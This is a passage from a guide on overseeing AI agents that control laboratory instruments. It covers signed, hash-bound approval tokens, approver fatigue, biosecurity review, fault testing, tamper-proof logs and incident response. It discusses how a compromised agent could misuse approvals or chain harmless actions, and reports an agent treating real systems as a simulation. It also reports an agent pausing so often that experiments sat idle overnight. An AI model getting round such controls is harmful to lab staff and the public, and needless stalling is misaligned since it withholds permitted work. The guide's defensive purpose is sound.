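| Instrument | Laser station 2 | Prevents use on another machine |
| Action | Laser anneal | Prevents use for another function |
| Hash of the values | a91f… | Reveals any change to the request |
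| Approver | Safety officer | Records who is responsible |
| Time issued and expiry | 14:06 and 14:16 | Limits how long the approval lasts |

LAP's draft also lists a "scope" field without defining it.

The hash ties the approval to 5 watts and 20 seconds. Before calculating it, the software converts the values to standard units, puts them in a fixed order, and adds the names of the instrument and the action. A request for 5,000 milliwatts therefore produces the same hash as one for 5 watts. If the agent submits the token with a request for 50 watts, the software calculates the hash of the new request, finds that it doesn't match the one in the token, and refuses the request. The agent can't put a new hash into the token because that would invalidate the officer's signature.

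The token works only once because the station's software adds its number to a list of accepted tokens. If the agent presents token 4471 again at 14:10, the software finds the number on the list and refuses. The software can delete the number after 14:16, when the token has expired. Without the list, the agent could repeat the 20-second anneal nearly 30 times before the token expired. An assessor should check that the list survives a restart.

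Because both the request and the token pass through the agent, the approver's screen should calculate the hash from the values it displays. Otherwise the approver might sign for values that never appeared on the screen. The screen should also show any value that software filled in, since the approver may have had a different one in mind. For example, when an agent gives LAP a loosely worded goal, such as a "fine-step" scan, the instrument's software proposes a step of 0.01 degrees and lists this as an assumption.

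The hash covers only the requested values. If somebody swaps the sample at 14:08, the token remains valid, even though the officer approved heating a different material. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists sample mix-ups and contamination among the problems that make biological experiments deviate from their plans. A short expiry time and a barcode check just before the laser fires would reduce the risk of heating the wrong sample.

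### What the token cannot prevent

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a token in their design proves that somebody signed it, but not that they read it. They suggest limiting the rate of S3 requests and requiring two approvers, though each approver may assume that the other has checked.

An intruder who has taken over the instrument's own software could also make it ignore the token or report that an open door is closed. LAP therefore treats the software's report about the interlocks as advisory and relies on the physical interlocks as the last defence.

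A laboratory may also understate an action's class, through carelessness or to avoid frequent approval requests. The signature on the instrument's description would still be valid. Zhu and colleagues think an attacker could exploit this more easily than they could take over the instrument's software. They propose a minimum class for each type of action on each type of instrument, but nobody has drawn up the list of instrument types this requires. Until then, a laboratory can have someone who doesn't use the instrument every day set the classes with the harm list at hand.

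A compromised agent can still misuse whatever people have approved. It can also combine two S1 actions that are dangerous together, and neither will trigger an approval request. LAP leaves checking for such combinations to a coordinating program that oversees the whole workflow, so a laboratory that connects an agent directly to a single instrument lacks this check.

LAP is a design without field results. Zhu and colleagues plan a trial on a laptop with a simulated X-ray instrument, including a test that changing any approved value invalidates the token. The trial would show whether the software works, but not whether safety officers make good decisions. A laboratory can use LAP's best idea without waiting for LAP, by having a scheduler or gateway hold hazardous commands for approval and tie each approval to exact values.

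### When nobody answers

According to the essay, when Claude was working on QuEra's lasers, it often stopped for confirmation before any action it judged even slightly risky. Some experiments stood idle overnight because nobody was there to reply. QuEra considered too much caution better than too little.

QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) doesn't mention the pauses. It describes people setting the scope and "reviewing every step", which can hardly mean that somebody approved each setting beforehand. In a related project, the agent evaluated about 12,500 combinations of control settings and later tuned the laser for a second wavelength in one unattended night. People had set the bounds, and the system reversed any setting that made the laser lose its frequency. This is closer to approving a plan in advance than to approving each change.

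The agent paused because it chose to ask, so these pauses cannot replace required approval. An agent asks only about dangers it recognises. Claude Mythos 5, which treated real computer systems as a simulation, would have seen little reason to ask. Voluntary questions are welcome, but software outside the agent has to hold each action that the laboratory has decided needs approval until a person approves it.

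If nobody answers a request for approval, the action shouldn't happen. But waiting can also do harm, for instance if a sample warms up on the bench while the request goes unread. The agent should ask before it starts a sequence that it can't safely interrupt. A laboratory can schedule hazardous steps for working hours, or arrange for someone on call to answer within a set time.

The agent should be able to stop a machine without permission when stopping is safe according to the harm list. Anthropic describes the University of Washington's agent as halting the DNA-copying machine at the right moment, but according to the essay, the agent first asks the researcher whether to stop or continue. If the researcher has gone home, the machine keeps running.

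### Approval by reflex

When requests are frequent, people may start to approve them without reading them. Zhu and colleagues call operator fatigue "a real failure mode", and the essay warns of a person who approves by reflex, but neither source provides measurements. The worry is reasonable, because staff in hospitals and control rooms are known to tune out alarms that are nearly always false. However, this doesn't show how many dangerous requests a laboratory's approvers would miss.

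For example, if someone receives 100 requests a day and one in 500 is dangerous, they will see a dangerous one about once every five days, after approving hundreds of harmless ones that may look almost the same.

A laboratory can measure how well its approvers catch errors. After telling them that it will run such tests, it can occasionally insert a request that contains a clear error, such as ten times the usual laser power, and connect it to a driver that records commands without sending them. If the approvers reject 12 out of 20 of these requests, approval stops roughly 60% of such errors, and the laboratory shouldn't rely on it as the main protection. The laboratory can also check how long approvals take, because someone who approves eight settings in one second can't have read them all.

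Zhu and colleagues propose sending fewer requests by using standing permissions for frequent S2 actions and keeping individual approval for actions that are hazardous and rare. This seems right, although a standing permission needs an expiry date and a cap on the number of uses, or it will outlast the experiment it was meant for.

The approver also has to be able to make the decision. The essay argues that this person needs the relevant evidence, enough time, an understanding of the alternatives, and the power to refuse. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's physical reasoning still needs expert oversight. At Genentech, an approver who knew nothing about foam would probably have approved Claude's plan to retry in the same well. A useful request would have included the camera image, the last error and the number of earlier attempts. It would also have explained the consequences of refusing,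 since people find it hard to say no if they think a week's work depends on saying yes.

### A safe action with a dangerous purpose

An approver can check the power, temperature and sample and still approve a harmful experiment. Moving a little liquid between two tubes is routine for the equipment, whether the experiment is meant to cure people or hurt them. Operating limits don't show whether an experiment is meant to do harm, and neither do LAP's classes, which describe what an action could do in the laboratory.

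This problem was central to the debate that followed AutoDNA's publication in *Nature*. 江 reports that AutoDNA's software checks programs, tracks the state of the instruments and schedules shared resources. Turner argues that such checks address errors in carrying out an experiment, and that screening for misuse requires assessing the proposed work separately.

In *Nature* news coverage quoted by Turner, the synthetic biologist Julius Lucks questioned whether AutoDNA had enough human oversight, because a user sets up an operation and then can't keep track of it. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's builders, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, including explicit human authorisation and the ability to monitor and pause experiments. In an accompanying commentary, James Zou wrote that "operational safety is not the same as biosecurity" and recommended screening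 experiments before they run.

Lucks and Chen disagree less than they seem to, because Chen accepts that people should authorise some steps. Who those people are and what they check matters more than the remaining disagreement. Someone watching the run may notice a jammed plate but not the experiment's purpose. The user who requested the experiment is also the wrong person to approve its purpose. EOS sends its approval requests to the user, which protects the user from the agent's mistakes but doesn't protect other people if the user requests a harmful experiment.

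Someone who knows the field and did not request the work should therefore review its purpose before it starts. The reviewer should see the whole campaign, because a single step reveals little about the goal. Turner also recommends controlling who has access and recording who authorised the work. AutoDNA's agents revise each experiment based on the last one's results, so an approval should name the goal and the permitted materials. If the agent proposes changing either, the plan should go back to the reviewer.

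The AutoDNA paper is weak evidence of an immediate danger. Turner notes that it neither shows that novices could do dangerous biological work nor measures how much the system would help them. He wants tests in which people use the complete system, to find out whether screening catches risky experiments before they run, which can't be learned from testing what the model writes in a chat.

How much review a laboratory needs depends on what its machines can handle and who can use them. A cloud laboratory that accepts outside customers and a wide range of materials should have a qualified reviewer before an agent takes its first order. A teaching laboratory that gives its agent only water and food dye probably needs only a one-line statement of purpose, as long as someone controls which materials are stocked.

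## Test the whole laboratory, and plan how to stop and recover

Some faults appear only when the whole laboratory is tested, because its parts can fail in combination even if the limits are sound, the approvers are careful and the agent behaves well. For example, a scheduler might hold a laser command for approval, lose its lock on the laser while it waits, and fire the laser anyway when the approval arrives.

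### Five stages of acceptance testing

The tests should start where mistakes would do little harm. Before testing begins, the laboratory should write down which results would make it stop, because people find it easier to excuse a bad result once they have seen it.

| Stage | What runs | Result that should halt progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulation | The real agent, scheduler and checks, with simulated instruments | A command outside the limits gets through |
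| 2. Harmless materials | Real instruments with water, dye and an empty gripper | A measurement disagrees with the log, or a machine moves unexpectedly |
| 3. Induced faults | The same set-up, with faults that staff create on purpose | A machine moves when a check should have blocked it, or reaches its safe state too late |
| 4. Supervised runs | Real materials, with a trained person beside the stop button | The person has to step in to prevent harm |
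| 5. Unattended runs | Real materials, with somebody on call | An alarm reaches nobody, a record is missing, or a machine stops for no known reason |

After a halt, the laboratory should fix the cause and repeat the whole stage, since a repair can break something that used to work. It should return to the first stage whenever it introduces a new model, driver or instrument.

Simulation can test the software around the agent as well as the agent itself. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, researchers at the University of Toronto connected their agent to a simulator that returned stored data from a real instrument that separates mixtures and identifies chemicals by mass. They left the agent's tools and submission checks unchanged and ran 23 campaigns without using more material. But the data came from one plate of 28 samples, so the agent could encounter only faults that had occurred on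 that plate.

Canty, Bennett and colleagues warn in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs* that a digital copy gradually becomes a less accurate match for the real system. The laboratory should therefore compare the copy's predictions with fresh measurements before each round of tests. They also describe "frugal twins", which are cheap, simplified systems similar to RABIT's test bed. Researchers can try out a workflow on them before sending it to a larger facility.

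Weighing the plate during a test with harmless materials catches many errors. If the agent puts 100 microlitres of water into each of 96 wells, the plate should gain about 9.6 grams. If it gains 8.8 grams, about eight wells' worth of water is missing, even if the log lists 96 successful transfers. Somebody also has to confirm what is in each position. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a chemistry system that will not start until a technician has signed in on site and certified the layout of the vials.

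### Faults created on purpose

The Carnegie Mellon team tested its set-up with six faults before it ran the dye experiment. noze lists them as a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved.

These are good faults to start with because they are common and safe to create. However, every block came before the arm started moving, so the results don't show what happens if a camera fails or someone presses the emergency stop during a movement. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* also acknowledges that neither its emergency stop nor its "Stop" control was tried during the physical campaign. The essay *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* suggests further tests, including conflicting actions, outdated information and revoked access.

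The Toronto system's software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls, for reasons such as a full queue or a sample that was already waiting. This shows that the checks worked in ordinary use. It doesn't show what share of dangerous requests they would stop, because nobody had inserted any. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, propose labelling each induced fault so that testers can measure four things separately:

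- how often an operation breaks a safety rule
- what share of hazardous actions the checks intercept
- what share of normal actions they block by mistake
- how long the system takes to get from the failure to a safe state

Their framework is mostly a proposal, not yet validated on hardware, but a laboratory can use the four measures now. Nuclear engineers have a similar practice. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has published research on using induced faults to estimate "coverage", roughly the chance that a digital control system handles a fault correctly once it occurs.

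The laboratory should repeat the same fault tests with a fixed script in place of the agent. *Alpha* (2026) did this over 150 episodes of robotic manipulation. Slipping actuators, out-of-date perception and positions beyond the robot's reach caused the same failure rates whether a language model or a script was in control. If a laboratory gets that result, it needs a better gripper or sensor, because changing the model would not reduce these failures.

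Staff should create only faults that would be harmless if every software check failed. For example, they can remove a plate while the gripper is empty, but they shouldn't bridge a thermal fuse to test whether the software alone prevents overheating.

### From supervised to unattended work

If the person supervising the machine has to help six times in a day, even just to fetch a plate or straighten a tube, the laboratory isn't ready to run unattended overnight, however good the results were.

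An agent's first unattended work should be work that can do little harm. In the Toronto campaign, the agent's longest period without a message from a researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, and in that time it submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results. People had prepared all the reactions beforehand, and the agent could only measure them. A laboratory could do the same for its first unattended nights and let the agent start reactions only after that.

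### How much the published figures prove

Six successes out of six sounds perfect, but a fairly unreliable system could achieve it by luck. If a system fails on a fraction *p* of faults, its chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For six tests, 0.05^(1/6) is about 0.61, so *p* is about 39%. For more than about 30 tests without a failure, *p* is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests. The table applies the method to published results and adds a target for comparison. The row with five failures uses the equivalent calculation for results with failures.

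| Result | Failures seen | Highest failure rate still compatible with it |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon, 6 induced faults | 0 | 39% |
| QuEra, 43 faults that arose naturally | 0 | 6.7% |
| Target: 299 tests without a failure | 0 | 1.0% |
| QuEra, 700 induced faults | 5 | 1.5% |

The laboratory needs about 300 tests with no failures to show a failure rate below 1%. If one test fails, it needs roughly 470 in total, with no second failure. It should set the number of tests in advance, because a team that keeps testing until the results look good can eventually pass by chance.

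The 39% was calculated as if the six faults were independent samples of the faults the laboratory will meet, but the researchers chose them. Passing the missing-plate test 300 times would show that the system reliably detects a missing plate, but not that it would detect a cracked one.

QuEra has much better evidence, from 100 timed trials of its finished script on each of seven classes of disturbance. The script recovered the laser in 695 of the 700 trials, and the same condition of the test rig caused all five failures. The script did not report success in any of the five, so there were no false reports of success, which puts their rate below about 0.4%. A false report would have been worse than a failed recovery, because the quantum computer might have continued with the laser at the wrong frequency. During the pilot, in a room with people walking around, the laser also lost its frequency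 43 times by itself, and the system recovered it every time.

The 1.5% is less certain than it looks because the calculation treats the failures as independent, when they have a common cause. If that cause became more frequent, so would the failures.

A similar calculation applies to long runs. After the agent tuned the laser's control settings, the laser kept its lock for about 19 hours unattended. At the earlier rate of 1.6 losses an hour, it would have lost the lock about 30 times, so the improvement is clear. But 19 hours without a loss is still compatible with a rate of up to 3/19, or about 0.16 losses an hour, which is more than one in an eight-hour night.

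### Why an attacker changes the calculation

QuEra's 99.3% is an average over seven classes of disturbance, each with the same number of trials. If all five misses were in one class, the script would have failed in 5% of that class's trials, and an attacker would use only that class. If the attacker could also recreate the condition that caused the misses, the script might fail nearly every time, even though the average would still be correct for ordinary disturbances.

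An attacker at Carnegie Mellon would likewise ignore the six faults that the system blocks and look for a seventh. Running more random trials doesn't solve this, because the attacker doesn't choose at random. Somebody who did not build the system should look for the worst case, using harmless materials and keeping the physical protections in place. The laboratory should report what that person tried and found separately from the reliability figure.

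### Records that the agent cannot alter

An agent's transcript shows what the agent read, wrote and requested but, as the essay points out, it is not evidence of what the instruments physically did. Zhang and colleagues propose that each driver return "accepted", "completed" or "failed" instead of an ambiguous "done".

For each action, an investigator needs to be able to find:

- **The request:** the exact values and units, the account that sent them, and the run they belonged to.
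- **The basis for it:** the readings, images and text the agent had at that moment, including any that were missing or out of date.
- **The decision:** which check or person allowed or blocked the action, and why.
- **The outcome:** the device's reply and the raw messages sent to and from it.
- **The set-up:** the versions of the model, driver and safety settings, the calibration, and the identity of the sample.

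Du and colleagues would also log who held the instrument's lock and any override by an operator. Changes that people make need to be logged too. Twenty minutes after approving the Toronto campaign, the researcher decided to measure every sample and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign's record, outside the approval step. Nothing went wrong, but an intruder with access to that record could have raised the limit the same way.

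In Zhang and colleagues' design, the software sends a command only after it has saved the request and the decision, so the machine waits if the disk is full. The logs should go to a separate computer where the agent's account cannot change or delete them. Each entry should include both the time on the device's clock and the time the entry arrived, because messages from different machines can arrive out of order.

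The laboratory can check the log against cheap sensors on a separate connection, such as a balance under the plate, a power meter on the heater and a stand-alone temperature logger. Someone should compare their readings with the log after every run at first, and later after a random sample of runs. If the log records a heater as off while the meter shows it drawing 500 watts, the next run shouldn't start.

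An independent sensor protects against people's mistakes as well as an agent's. QuEra compared the agent's laser settings with those of an experienced specialist, using an instrument that the agent's optimisation could not affect. The specialist's settings had left a resonance near 220 kilohertz that the usual instruments did not show, and the agent's settings suppressed it about a thousandfold.

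Good records also settle ordinary disputes. According to the essay, Anthropic says in its announcement that QuEra's earlier recovery script took four specialists several months, while QuEra says it took two to three weeks. For one of Tetsuwan's pipetting results, Anthropic reports success in 31 of 45 sessions and Tetsuwan reports 33. Nobody outside the companies can tell which figures are right.

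### A safe state for each machine

The harm list should already record a safe state for each machine, a condition it can stay in without harming anyone or ruining what it holds. The table gives some likely safe states.

| Machine | What a simple power cut could do | Likely safe state |
|---|---|---|
| DNA-copying machine | Leave the sample warm | Cycling stopped, sample held at 4 °C |
| Vessel with a reaction that gives off heat | Stop the cooling and stirring | Heater and additions off, cooling and stirring on |
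| Robot arm holding an open vessel | Release the grip or let the arm sag | Arm still, brakes on, grip maintained |
| Centrifuge | Leave the rotor coasting | Motor off, lid locked until the rotor stops |
| Incubator with irreplaceable cells | Let the cells cool | Running at the last approved temperature |

The 4 °C hold is the one that the University of Washington's system uses, according to the essay.

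The safe state may change during a run. Switching everything off may be fine before an agent adds a reactive chemical, but halfway through the addition the vessel may need an hour of cooling. The plan should give a safe state for each phase, and the machine's own controller should be able to put the machine into that state without the agent, the scheduler or the network. Cooling that has to continue needs a backup power supply.

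The laboratory should compare how long it needs to respond to a failure with how long it has before the failure becomes dangerous. Suppose a reaction heats a vessel by 0.5 °C a minute when the cooling fails. A vessel that starts at 70 °C will reach an 80 °C limit in 20 minutes, or sooner if the reaction speeds up as it gets hotter. Someone on call who lives 40 minutes away would arrive too late, so the backup has to be automatic.

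*Safe-SDL* responds to a failed operation by aborting it, rolling it back and logging what happened. But software can't undo some physical steps, such as adding acid to a vessel. Zhang and colleagues would mark such steps as irreversible in the device's description, so that the system can require stricter approval or forbid automatic retries. Restarting equipment can also be dangerous. If a stirrer stops while a pump keeps adding chemicals, the chemicals can build up and react all at once when the stirrer starts again. After a power failure, machines should stay in their safe states until a person restarts them.

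### Isolating the agent and carrying on by hand

The laboratory should decide beforehand who may stop a run, and that person shouldn't need a senior colleague's permission. The response can follow this order:

1. **Make the machines safe.** Staff use local controls to put each machine into its safe state, starting with those that could hurt someone.
2. **Hold the queue.** Stopping the agent doesn't stop work it has already submitted, or a script that runs without it. The Toronto instrument's queue holds up to 20 runs. At 15 minutes each, the time the researchers assumed in their simulation, a full queue would keep the instrument busy for five hours.
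3. **Cut the agent off.** Staff revoke its locks, disable its accounts and block its route to the equipment, but keep the sensors and alarms connected. If the agent is still sending dangerous commands, this has to happen at the same time as the first step.
4. **Preserve the evidence.** Staff copy the logs, the agent's full conversation, the files it read and the current safety settings before anyone restarts or reinstalls anything. Disconnecting a computer from the network usually preserves more than switching it off. They also photograph the bench and keep the samples and waste. If an outside company hosts the model, the laboratory should ask it at once to keep its records, since it may delete them on a schedule.
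5. **Replace the credentials.** Someone changes every password and key the agent could have used, working from a computer the agent never had access to.

Until investigators know the cause, staff should treat results as provisional back to the last point at which an independent sensor confirmed the log.

To continue by hand, staff need a printed procedure, a list of what each vessel contains, and access to the instruments' own controls. None of these should depend on the agent's computer. The agent's record of the contents may be wrong, so a technician should check anything hazardous before moving it. Before the agent returns, staff should reinstall its software from reviewed copies, confirm that the safety settings match their saved checksums, and repeat the acceptance tests. The laboratory should repeat its practice run without the agent once or twice a year to check that the printed procedure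 still matches the equipment.

### Who answers for the result

The law places duties on people and organisations, not on the agent. In the EU, these duties fall mainly on the manufacturer, anyone who combines or substantially changes machines, and the employer.

The EU's new Machinery Regulation sets health and safety requirements for the design and construction of machinery. EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU* explains that they are aimed at manufacturers. Most of the regulation doesn't apply until 20 January 2027, a date also given in a Northern Ireland Assembly document on how the rules affect Northern Ireland. According to Baker McKenzie, machinery placed on the EU market before then must comply with the 2006 directive.

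Both laws exempt machinery specially designed and built for research and meant for temporary use in a laboratory. A rig that a university builds for one project may qualify. A commercial liquid handler doesn't become exempt when a university buys it, and a permanent installation for general research doesn't qualify because it isn't temporary. A laboratory that combines a robot arm and other machines into a single system for its own use may count as that system's manufacturer. Under the new regulation, a laboratory may also count as a manufacturer if it modifies a machine in a way the maker did not foresee and the change creates a new hazard that calls for new protection. Giving an agent control of an arm could be such a change, so the laboratory should get legal advice first.

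Under an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will be part of the Machinery Regulation instead of applying through the AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). These requirements concern AI that performs a safety function. A model that decides whether a person is too close to a robot arm performs one, but an agent that picks a temperature within fixed limits probably doesn't.

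The regulation also includes cybersecurity requirements. IBF Solutions reports that European trade unions opposed postponing them, arguing that the danger of remote access to machines was not new. A buyer should check the current legal text before relying on the January date for these requirements.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software with a data connection that companies sell in the EU. Under the Act's timetable as adopted, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most of their other duties, including secure design and security updates, begin on 11 December 2027. The Act has no general exemption for research equipment. It excludes medical and diagnostic devices that have their own EU rules, so it may cover a research sequencer but not a diagnostic one. It also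 excludes software that a laboratory writes for itself and never supplies to others, so the laboratory is responsible for finding and fixing flaws in that software.

Employers still have duties when equipment is exempt from these product laws. EU countries' workplace safety laws, which implement directives on general safety, work equipment, and chemical and biological agents, require employers to assess risks and protect their workers, whether the equipment is a home-made rig or a commercial robot. The details vary by country, including how far the law protects students who aren't employees, so a teaching laboratory should ask its safety office.

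The essay recommends naming the people responsible before a run starts, including who approves the procedure, who can interrupt it and who investigates a disputed result. The employer should also name who signed off on the acceptance tests. That person needs enough authority to refuse, because the researchers waiting for the equipment will usually want it approved.
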